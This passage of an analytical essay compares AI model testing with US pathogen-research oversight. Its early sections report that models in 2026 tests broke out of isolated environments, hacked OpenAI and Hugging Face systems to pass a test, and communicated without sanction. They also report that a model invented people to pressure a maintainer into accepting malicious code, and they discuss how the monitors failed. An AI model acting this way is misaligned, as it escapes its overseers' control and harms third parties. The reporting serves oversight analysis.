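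His critics also drew on virology. One asked whether a scientist with a new strain of Ebola should spray it around an airport and wait, or study it in a BSL-4 laboratory. A defender of ARC replied that the group had done the equivalent of studying it in the laboratory, because its controls were stricter than any GPT-4 had been under before or would be under afterwards. The critic answered that a real BSL-4 laboratory for software would have no connection to the outside world, whereas ARC had used cloud servers and a member of the public. ARC's test was better than releasing the model without one, but it did not fully contain the model.

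Other objections were more about the future. A supervisor who reads every message can stop a harmful one only if they recognise it, and a sufficiently capable model might write code the supervisor doesn't understand. Critics also worried about the precedent, because a procedure that was safe with GPT-4 might be disastrous with a later model. One person asked what ARC would have done if the model had succeeded. Another wanted testers to commit in advance to a point at which they would stop making models more frightening. OpenAI also later released a more capable version than the one ARC tested, which made the test a weaker guide to the release.

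### The July 2026 incidents

Three years later, two organisations lost control of tests within weeks of each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models taking an internal cybersecurity test reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, mainly to find ways of passing the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in separate environments took part in unsanctioned communication.

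The trouble had started in training, where agents had already found ways in May to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not allowed either in many of those environments. One team noticed some of this late that month. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not understand what the earlier signs meant. They repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

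OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to cover. The account of the earlier weeks therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own inquiry, which it checked with advisers.

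The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Vermeer had suggested that an incident might make restraint possible, and this one did lead to a pause, but only in one company's own training.

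The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

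AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the models did not have to escape from anything. Some tasks were also set up wrongly, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. AISI cannot say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

### How well the defence holds up

Christiano's argument depended on comparing the risk of testing with that of a release that was about to happen anyway. OpenAI's research model was not awaiting release, so the company could not justify the risk of testing it by pointing to a larger risk from deployment. Both organisations also ran their tests with fewer safeguards than the public versions of the models have, so for this kind of harm, a single test run was probably more dangerous than a single customer session. Deployment could still carry more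 total risk, because customers use a model far more often than testers and some of them intend harm.

Precautions had also slackened in one important respect as the models grew more capable, and the critics who worried about precedent in 2023 look right about this. ARC had a researcher step through GPT-4's actions one by one. In July 2026, OpenAI did not run its monitors for dangerous reasoning on the tests, although it already used them on many training runs. The company says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its exercise live, and discovered the problem when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

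Other parts of the defence hold up better. Christiano was comparing chances of an AI takeover, and neither incident came close to one. He also considered training more dangerous than testing, and OpenAI's problems did begin in training. His main fear, that people would underestimate their models, fits both cases. But underestimating a model also makes testing it dangerous, because testers have to choose their precautions before they know the capability they are trying to measure. A virologist who enhances a pathogen has the same problem and can prepare for the worst plausible result. AISI has now similarly concluded that testers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its instructions and should limit in advance what it can access.

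Neither test was meant to give a model a new ability, which makes both incidents look more like failures of containment than like gain-of-function experiments. The closest counterpart in pathogen policy is therefore the biosafety manual, but someone should also have to justify risky conditions before a test begins, as in research oversight. AISI now requires such a justification for internet access. OpenAI has made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. These rules govern how a test is run and don't require anyone to predict every ability a model might have.

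The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retells the year's AI incidents as a series of virus leaks, with an imaginary member of the public asking more and more urgently why nobody is investigating. She contrasts virology, which is subject to institutional, local and federal rules, with an AI industry that regulates itself. This is a fair use of the analogy by Byrnes's standard, since it makes one point, about outside oversight. But it makes virology's oversight look better than it has been, given the safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 and the EcoHealth studies that no special reviewer saw. The contrast also fits OpenAI better than AISI, a government institute whose job includes finding such dangers before they reach the public, and which still ran a test it could not control.

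## Whether a dangerous capability can be defined in advance

Anyone who sets a threshold has to define in words which capabilities are dangerous before those capabilities exist. OpenAI and AISI could tighten how they run tests without settling that first. In the US rules on pathogen research, almost anyone could apply the 2012 definition, although it left out the coronaviruses. The later definitions cover more research and leave more of the decision to the reader. Critics of the rules think the government has tried to define dangerous research four times and produced vague wording every time, which is too harsh on the 2012 definition.

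### The wording of the four policies

A reviewer has to judge how likely a dangerous result is and how much harm it could do under the wording of all four policies: the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) and the policy of July 2026.

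| Policy | How likely the result must be | What harm must be in prospect |
|---|---|---|
| DURC, 2012 | "Reasonably anticipated", with no definition | Knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" |
| P3CO, 2017 | "Reasonably anticipated", with no definition | A pathogen that is "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" |
| Category 1 (DURC), 2024 | "Reasonably anticipated", meaning a "non-trivial likelihood" | Misuse that needs "no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat |
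| Category 2 (pandemic pathogens), 2024 | The same | A pathogen "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" that "may pose a significant threat" |
| Banned research, 2026 | The research seeks or achieves the outcome, or has "a substantial risk" of achieving it | The research "could result in significant negative societal consequences" |
| Research needing review, 2026 | The research "could potentially result in" the outcome | The same |

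Officials have had much less trouble describing the outcomes that worry them. Scientists and officials have worked with nearly the same list of seven experiment types since 2012. The list reappears in the 2017 framework, where HHS told reviewers to take "extra care" with proposals of those kinds, and again in the 2026 ban. This record is fairly good evidence against the charge that nobody can describe a dangerous experiment.

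But some small edits to the list matter. In 2012 and 2017, work that disrupted immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness counted only if it had no "clinical or agricultural justification". The 2026 policy removes that exception and refers instead to disrupting a "beneficial" immune response, without defining "beneficial". It also extends the list, in a footnote, to mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

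Competent readers disagree over the words about likelihood and harm. To apply the 2017 definition, a funding official had to reasonably anticipate that research would produce a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and likely to cause serious disease. This required predicting both the result of the research and how the resulting pathogen would behave. The official also had to decide what counted as "highly transmissible" and "highly virulent". Other parts of the framework were much easier to apply. A pathogen found in nature never counted as enhanced, however dangerous it was, and neither did one that resulted from surveillance or from developing and producing vaccines.

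The 2012 policy covered only 15 agents, so most researchers did not face these questions. For the rest, the phrase "directly misapplied" did not specify how many steps could separate a published result from a weapon. The 2024 wording about "minor" modification is a little more helpful, because reviewers at least have to consider how much work a misuser would still have to do.

### What "reasonably anticipated" meant

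Officials used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" from 2012 without defining it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the phrase was used under the P3CO framework and found no standard for interpreting it (*Public Health Preparedness*, January 2023). The framework referred readers to a 2016 report for examples, but those examples mostly repeated the definition.

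GAO interviewed ten specialists in biosafety and related fields. One pointed out that some people could take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not to result, and others that it was certain to result. On either reading, an experiment with a one-in-three chance of producing a pandemic pathogen would go unreviewed, which is surely not what the framework was meant to allow.

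Staff at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO that the wording of the criteria allowed subjective interpretation and that more clarity would help, while NIH officials said the criteria were well defined. But the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, and had told its staff to refer proposals when in doubt. GAO took this as a sign that the criteria were less clear than NIH officials said.

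That institute had also made all three referrals HHS had received by September 2022. Three referrals in nearly five years might mean that such research is rare or that officials were reading the phrase narrowly. HHS couldn't tell which, because its reviewers saw only what a funding agency chose to send them. This is a worse consequence of vague wording than an occasional wrong decision, since nobody outside the agency would know a decision had been made.

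Nine days after GAO published its findings, the government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, met to consider draft recommendations. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), the board's working groups thought the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen was "too narrow" because it required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. On a strict reading, a virus that killed a small share of the people it infected might not count, even if it infected almost everyone. The draft would have covered pathogens that were "moderately or highly" transmissible "and/or" "moderately or highly" virulent, provided they were also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security.

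The draft also dropped "directly misapplied" from the definition of DURC. The working groups worried that the phrase could keep research that posed a serious threat, whether deliberate or accidental, from being identified. They also wanted to remove the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a fast review process for urgent cases. Jeremy Kamil, a Louisiana State University scientist, urged great caution about removing the exclusions because the country depends on surveillance to find new variants.

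But the working groups kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated". They acknowledged that anyone applying the definition of DURC must rely on the best information available, and that this "entails uncertainty". Zimmer and Mueller reported that Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins applauded the phrase "reasonably anticipated". People who want broad oversight have reason to like it because it can cover dangers that no list includes.

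The definition of "reasonably anticipated" finally came in May 2024. A result meets it if people with relevant expertise would expect the result "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be highly confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This rules out both readings that GAO's specialist described, and a one-in-three chance now clearly counts.

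A one-in-a-hundred chance is harder to classify. Many people would call it highly unlikely, but many would also call it far from trivial if the result could be a pandemic. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, commented on a draft of the policy in *Mitigating Risks from Dual Use Research*. It welcomed the definition but asked for two additions: a questionnaire to help researchers judge how likely an outcome was, and a set of minimum R<sub>0</sub> values for commonly studied respiratory pathogens. R<sub>0</sub> is the average number of people whom one infected person would infect in a population without immunity.

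A questionnaire would probably make committees more consistent. The R<sub>0</sub> values would give a firm threshold in theory, but scientists can't measure how an altered virus spreads among people without letting it spread. They would have to infer the number from experiments on cells and animals, and reviewers who disagreed about "likely" would disagree about the inference too.

According to GAO, HHS was still working in March 2025 on GAO's recommendation to set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". Two months later, the president's executive order sent the 2024 policy, including its definition, back for revision.

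### The Boston University virus

While the advisory board was working on its recommendations, an experiment exposed another gap in the wording. In October 2022 a team at Boston University reported that it had made a chimeric coronavirus by combining parts of the original Covid strain and the Omicron variant. In mice, the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain but more deadly than Omicron.

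The hybrid was more dangerous than Omicron, as people who thought the study needed federal review pointed out, but less dangerous than the original strain, which the university used for its comparison. The P3CO framework covered pathogens that resulted from "the enhancement of the transmissibility and/or virulence of a pathogen", but it did not specify what to compare a hybrid with.

The dispute was also about funding. Zimmer and Mueller reported that, according to the university, the study had escaped government vetting partly because no federal funds had paid for it, though federal money had helped develop the tools. A perfect definition would not have closed that gap, because the rules depend on grants.

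None of the other three policies specifies a baseline either. The 2024 definition applies to an enhanced pathogen regardless of the organism it came from. This helps when the ancestor is harmless, but not when there are two harmful ancestors. The 2026 ban refers to "enhancing" and "increasing" without specifying the starting point. AI companies have done better. Anthropic's first policy compared a model's contribution to misuse with that of search engines and textbooks, so a reader at least knows what the model has to exceed.

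### The 2026 text, read closely

A vague definition does more damage when meeting it leads to refusal, as it does under the July 2026 policy, than when it leads to a review. Even so, that policy is worded more loosely than its predecessors in several places.

The policy keeps the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word, including the "non-trivial likelihood", but attaches it to a different phrase, "has the potential". That phrase is not in the definition of either class of research. It determines other duties, such as when a university must set up a review committee. The ban depends on "a substantial risk", which the policy does not define, though it is presumably larger than a non-trivial one. A scientist whose experiment has a one-in-ten chance of a listed outcome still can't tell whether the policy forbids the work or only requires a review.

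Under the instructions for research already under way, scientists should halt work if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Read literally, this covers any project with a non-trivial likelihood of potentially leading to an outcome that could do harm. A careful biologist could conclude that many projects fit that description.

The drafters did define the harm itself, but the definition is close to circular. "Significant negative societal consequences" means an event with "a substantially negative outcome" or substantially negative effects on areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The examples are more useful, and include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Harms to several sectors, including tourism, hunting and fishing, can also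 be significant when added together.

These examples set quite a low threshold. A bad season of ordinary influenza can fill hospitals, so nearly any work that made an influenza virus spread more easily might meet the test. The test also requires only that the research "could" have such consequences, with no minimum probability. The harm may also include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread, so an experiment might qualify even if the organism never left the laboratory.

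According to a footnote, however, some research will help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, and this benefit "should be weighed against" the potential harm. Elsewhere the policy rests on the premise that the benefits of some research don't outweigh its risks, so nobody should do it "in any circumstance". If a reviewer has to weigh the benefits to decide whether a project is dangerous, the ban contains a risk-benefit review but gives no criteria for it. The 2017 framework had eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.

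The clearest contradiction concerns the middle class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Agencies may fund it after review, and the scientists must then follow an approved risk mitigation plan. But according to the U.S. government's definition, such a plan is not one "to allow for the performance of DGOF or potential DGOF research". Taken literally, this means that the plan required for the research does not permit it.

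The drafters probably meant that a plan should change the experiment until the danger is gone, since the definition also requires modifications "to ensure no DGOF research will be conducted". But this wording doesn't specify how much danger may remain. If none may remain, almost no research would be permitted, because a project with no chance of a dangerous outcome wouldn't have needed the plan. If some chance may remain, scientists need to know how much.

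Agencies could resolve much of this in their guidance. Marc Lipsitch thought the policy might prove too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how agencies implemented it, and called that range the policy's "error bars". The text also fits the reading of Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, who thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases, as quoted by SEJ.

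When the executive order behind the policy came out in May 2025, Lipsitch told *Science* that he would have been "95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it, according to the Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*. He worried about how the Trump administration would carry it out. Other experts already found the order's wording vague and overly broad. When a specialist's opinion of a rule depends that much on who will apply it, the wording leaves a lot to that person's judgment.

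### One project under four policies

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to change the host range of an animal virus to learn what to watch for in the wild. The virus has never caused a human outbreak and isn't on any official list. Experts think there is about a one-in-ten chance that the altered virus could spread between humans, but they can't say how ill it would make anyone.

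The 2012 policy doesn't apply to this experiment, because the virus isn't one of the 15 listed agents, even though the experiment is one of the seven listed types. Officials would reach that answer immediately and agree on it, but they might also agree that the policy should cover the experiment.

In 2017 the team's funding agency would have had to decide whether it reasonably anticipated an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. An official who took this to mean "more likely than not" would have let the proposal through without referral. So would one who insisted that the pathogen be "likely highly virulent", since nobody knew whether it would be. An official who erred on the side of inclusion might have referred it. The team might also have called its project surveillance, which was excluded, but that would have been a stretch because the exclusion was for work such as sampling and sequencing.

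The 2024 policy gives a clearer result. Category 1 might not apply because it still depended on lists of agents, although the lists were much longer and the category also covered unlisted agents that the national biosafety manual recommended handling at BSL-3 or above. Category 2 had no list. A one-in-ten chance is hard to call trivial, and the policy specifically counted changes in host range that help a pathogen infect and spread between people. Committees could still argue about the unknown severity, but most would probably have sent the project up for review.

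Under the 2026 policy, the one-in-ten estimate doesn't affect the first test, because the team "seeks" a change in host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. The result then depends on whether the work "could" have significant negative societal consequences, and the policy doesn't define "could". If the work meets this harm test, no federal agency may fund it. Otherwise, the project also falls outside the review class, which has the same harm test. A team that openly aims at one of the seven outcomes therefore faces either a funding ban or no special review.

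The team could change that by proposing to study how the virus binds to cells, with a new host range as only a possible side effect. The question would then be whether the risk was "substantial", and the project might qualify for review, even though the laboratory work might be much the same. Scientists who know how to write proposals would learn this quickly.

The same project is thus exempt in 2012, probably unreviewed in 2017, probably reviewed in 2024 and probably banned in 2026. The outcome changed because the government changed its mind about how much to regulate. Vagueness explains only why the last three outcomes are uncertain. The 2012 policy is the only one that gives a definite answer, but it also has the worst coverage.

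### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

An AI developer has an advantage over a virologist here because it can test a model it has already trained. One might reasonably expect thresholds for existing models to be clearer than forecasts about viruses that nobody has made, and Anthropic expected something like that when it wrote its first policy in 2023.

A model might answer most written questions about dangerous biology correctly without having been shown to help a novice do anything in a laboratory. The EU's computing limit can be applied to it without assessing its capabilities. President Biden's revoked order would have required a judgement about whether the model made it "substantially" easier for non-experts to acquire a weapon. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for much the same judgement about the risk of catastrophic misuse. The word "substantially" is as open to interpretation as "reasonably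 anticipated" was.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had passed it. The company said the science wasn't developed enough to give decisive answers.

Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models had begun to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, because someone can know a great deal of biology and still fail at laboratory work. Anthropic called the space between these two conclusions a "zone of ambiguity".

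To get a better test, Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, which comes much closer to the feared danger than a written exam does. The results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so even a clear result would have applied to a model that was no longer the main concern. Virologists don't have this difficulty, because a virus stored in a freezer is still the same virus when the study ends.

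When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, it treated the model as if it had. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 on this basis, much as the NIH institute had told its staff to err on the side of inclusion. A precautionary rule like this makes a vague threshold workable inside one company, as long as the safeguards aren't too burdensome, and Anthropic found that these weren't.

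The ambiguity did more damage to what Anthropic hoped to achieve outside the company. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments and competitors its evidence and persuade them to act too. But a company that isn't sure whether its own model has crossed the threshold has a weak case for asking others to accept restrictions. Clearer tests wouldn't have fixed the other two problems Anthropic blamed, which were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at the higher levels that no company could provide alone.

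In both fields, the definition of a dangerous capability refers to a harm that nobody may ethically produce as a test, so reviewers have to argue from partial evidence. This problem remains even after the virus or model exists. Scientists who have made an altered virus still can't observe how it would spread through a city, and developers who have trained a model still can't observe what a determined novice would do with it over a year.

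### Two threshold decisions in late 2026

Two decisions later in the year show how much the answer depends on what a threshold measures.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, the company said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

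Like a decision under P3CO, this one is based on a forecast. The advantage is that it comes early, since a company that waited until it had measured a dramatic acceleration might have little time left to prepare. Because either observation or expectation is enough to meet the threshold, Anthropic also didn't have to prove that its current models had met it, which it had been unable to do in biology.

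But an outsider can't easily check an expectation. Five days earlier METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the extra speed probably came from AI's help with the research. The acceleration could therefore be observed, but the company still based its decision on the forecast. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers of the public version have to take a good deal on trust.

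The word "expected" in the threshold lets a cautious company act early, but it also lets a less cautious one wait. If Anthropic had expected less acceleration, it could have declared the threshold unmet, and a reader would have been no better able to object. METR had already criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

AISI's decision concerned behaviour its staff could observe. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that it had tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's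 rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in the company's framework.

The result is whether an agent took over the network, which can be judged without interpreting "reasonably anticipated". People who disagree about how dangerous the models are can still agree about what happened in the test. Another laboratory could also repeat it inexpensively, at a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

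### Measured tasks and anticipated harms

A measured task makes a clearer line than an anticipated harm, but passing the test shows only that a model can do that task. AISI's network had no defenders working to throw the intruder out, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and their ordinary safeguards were off. Someone still has to judge how much of that success would carry over to a real company with a security team, and the label "Critical" partly reflects that judgement. The test makes the judgement much better informed.

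The pathogen rules involved a similar trade-off. The 15-agent list was the clearest criterion in any of the four policies because it left no room for opinion, but it missed dangerous work for the same reason. The EU's computing limit is just as clear and just as indirect. Both measures replace a hard question about harm with an easier one about something people can count or look up, so they work only as well as that substitute tracks harm.

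That connection is closest in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, from the first intrusion to full control, without harming anyone. Biology has no equivalent, because testers can't let a model carry out a real biological attack. How well a dangerous capability can be defined in advance therefore depends more on the kind of danger than on whether the field is AI or virology. A biological threshold for AI models has most of the problems that the pathogen rules had, while a cybersecurity threshold avoids many of them.

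Where the connection is weak, it makes more sense to use the measurable line to decide which cases deserve a closer look, and to leave the final decision to judgement. Under the 2012 policy, a match with the two lists only triggered an assessment. Anthropic's treatment of biology is similar in effect, since it uses easy tests to determine when it can no longer assume that a model is safe. The 2026 policy removed the list and made the refusal depend directly on a judgement of harm, so the decision now depends most on the vaguest words in the text.

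Even a good test task can become outdated quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two models were beating AISI's hardest network every time. If a threshold had been based on the small network that spring, models of very different abilities would have crossed it before the end of the year. The 2012 agent list, despite its faults, lasted much longer. AISI will need a harder network, or one with human defenders, to distinguish the next model from these two.

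## Who applies the rules and what happens when they are broken

Even a well-worded threshold depends on someone to check the work against it and act on the result. Under the P3CO framework, several people shared that job, and a project could leave the process at most stages without the health department learning of it.

### The path of a P3CO case

Suppose that in 2019 a university virologist asked NIH for money to alter a respiratory virus. The university's committee had to approve the work first. Outside scientists then scored the proposal for merit, and NIH told them in its guidance to look for biohazards and judge the safety plans. If NIH was inclined to fund the proposal, staff went through a checklist of safety issues. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, a committee decided whether the proposal needed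 HHS review. If it did, the HHS review group advised the funding agency, which made the final decision.

A proposal went ahead as ordinary research if the staff or the NIAID committee judged that it fell outside the definition. According to GAO, the committee offered applicants whose work fell inside the definition a choice between going through the department's review, changing or removing the experiments that triggered it, and submitting a new proposal. Many scientists would rather drop one experiment than face another layer of scrutiny. Dropping it may have been good for safety, but the department's figures would not have reflected that.

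By July 2025, seven and a half years after the framework began, HHS had listed only four referrals on its website, all from NIH, up from three by September 2022. Researchers changed three of the projects, or removed parts of them, to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth was not funded. GAO does not report whether reviewers refused that project or it failed for another reason. For two of the four, reviewers recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but also concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question.

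One explanation is that few such projects existed. The definition was narrow, and most pathogen research isn't meant to make pathogens more dangerous. NIH officials told GAO that their agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list between December 2017 and June 2024. Only a small part of that work would have involved enhancing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Two other HHS agencies, ASPR and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had funded no DURC or enhanced pandemic pathogen research as of December 2024.

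The other explanation is that officials referred few of the projects they should have. To determine which explanation is right, an outsider would have to reclassify a sample of the proposals that NIH did not refer, and the framework never provided for that. The remaining evidence comes from individual cases, and the best-known one suggests that at least some projects deserved further review.

### The EcoHealth grant

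In 2014 NIAID began funding a five-year study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Two years later NIAID accepted EcoHealth's argument that the work fell outside the funding pause, but it required the researchers to stop and tell NIAID immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. NIH later decided that the work did not need P3CO review either.

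Officials were therefore worried enough to write a numerical limit into the grant, and that limit was clearer than anything in the government-wide policies. But they relied on the grantee to report when its research crossed the limit. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018 and that NIH had raised no concern at the time.

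Other failures are harder to dispute. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021, and NIH did not follow up on it until July 2021. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general faulted NIH for giving EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply with the special condition, and EcoHealth for being unable to obtain scientific records from Wuhan when NIH asked for them.

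HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024. In January 2025 it barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. The government had this severe penalty available all along but took more than five years from the missed deadline to impose it. Slow detection weakened enforcement here more than any lack of legal power did.

These findings are about how a grant was reported and supervised, and they hold regardless of where Covid came from. NIH said that the viruses known to have been studied under the grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have turned into it. GAO reviewed the literature on gain-of-function research and found no source that definitively attributed an outbreak to such work. Of the eight experts it interviewed, one thought that this research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another considered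 a laboratory accident possible.

### What the public was told

Outsiders had little chance of spotting cases like this. GAO reported in January 2026 that HHS agencies tell other parts of the government much more about their risk reviews than they tell the public. In December 2024, for example, they sent the White House a report on their DURC projects, including the risks they had found and the precautions in place. The public gets a brief account of the four P3CO cases and some totals from the Federal Select Agent Program, but no regular information on how many higher-risk projects the agencies support, what the reviews concluded, or what the researchers did to reduce the risks.

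FDA officials said they don't publish this information because nobody requires them to. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supported releasing more, including the number of proposals agencies had turned down because of risk. CDC officials also warned that some details could create a security problem, which is a reason to withhold the details of an experiment but hardly the totals.

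GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that all dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended at the time, and promised transparency once the new policy was in place. GAO had recommended in 2023 that HHS disclose who sits on the P3CO review group, what expertise they have and how they apply their criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

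Over the past decade GAO has made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research to HHS and other departments, and they have carried out all but nine. An auditor with good access can evidently achieve quite a lot without the power to give orders. But the recommendations on P3CO were among the nine. GAO's January 2026 audit examined only the procedures on paper, not whether agencies followed them, and it left out subawards, the arrangement through which EcoHealth had passed money to Wuhan.

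### Agencies that fund and judge

Richard Ebright's complaint that the same agencies fund research and judge it is accurate for the P3CO framework. NIH chose which proposals to send to the department, then made the funding decision after receiving the department's advice. The overlap is even greater for research that agencies carry out themselves. Committees inside NIH, CDC and FDA review their colleagues' work, and FDA managers told GAO that they weigh a project's risks partly against its potential value to the agency's mission.

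FDA officials also said that the agency had never denied funding or approval to a pathogen project because of its risks. There may still have been a good deal of negotiation, since committees can ask for changes and withhold approval until they are satisfied. ASPR is stricter than the rules require and refuses to fund any gain-of-function research. It gives up little by refusing, because it mainly funds vaccines and treatments on their way to approval. NIH would lose much more from a strict reading of the rules, because basic research on how pathogens work is a large part of what it is meant to fund.

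None of this proves that NIH let a dangerous project through to protect its own programme. The conflict of interest matters mostly because NIH kept its decisions secret. If it had published the proposals it decided not to refer, even in summary, other scientists could have challenged those decisions.

### The 2026 remedies

The July 2026 policy addresses several of these weaknesses. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or potential DGOF research. An official at the university must then certify the application. Under P3CO, there was no record when a project was not referred. Now, a researcher who says that a project falls in neither category has signed a statement that someone can check later.

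The U.S. government plans to do the checking through a single review body for all funding agencies, with named members who have declared no conflicts of interest. The body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of negative attestations each year. P3CO had no such sample of unreferred projects, and if the body uses it well, the public may eventually learn which explanation of the small caseload was right. But the policy sets no minimum, so a year without audits would comply. Even if the body audited the full 25%, a researcher who filed one false attestation would have a three-in-four chance of escaping a random audit.

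The penalties are severe relative to the chance of being caught. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, the same period that HHS imposed on EcoHealth. An institution can also be held responsible for an employee's violation. If a project unexpectedly turns out to be DGOF research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers are penalised for failing to recognise and report such a result, not for obtaining it, which gives honest scientists a reason to come forward. The policy is harsher on scientists who sincerely misread a definition that experts also dispute.

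The strongest clause may turn out to be a less conspicuous one, which requires recipients of federal money to accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false therefore has a financial reason to come forward, and probably knows more about the experiment than an auditor who reads a sample of forms.

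The policy makes the review body partly independent. The funding agencies set up the body, its members include government officials, and it can only make recommendations. It has about 90 days to review each case, or 30 days in an expedited review for an emergency or national security matter. It must publish a yearly account of its recommendations, so an agency that rejects one may have to explain why.

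The review body was due by 18 October 2026. Universities must set up their committees by 16 January 2027, and agencies must write the penalties into their grants and contracts by the same date. As of early December 2026, the system was too new to have a record of audits or penalties.

### Privately funded pathogen research

All these penalties depend on the offender wanting federal money, so they can't reach a company that funds its own research. The NSABB's draft findings of early 2023 described privately funded research with pandemic risks as largely hidden from view, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know (*NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*). GAO has urged the government to put one body in charge of assessing the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private work on pathogens with pandemic potential, but no such body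 existed as of December 2025.

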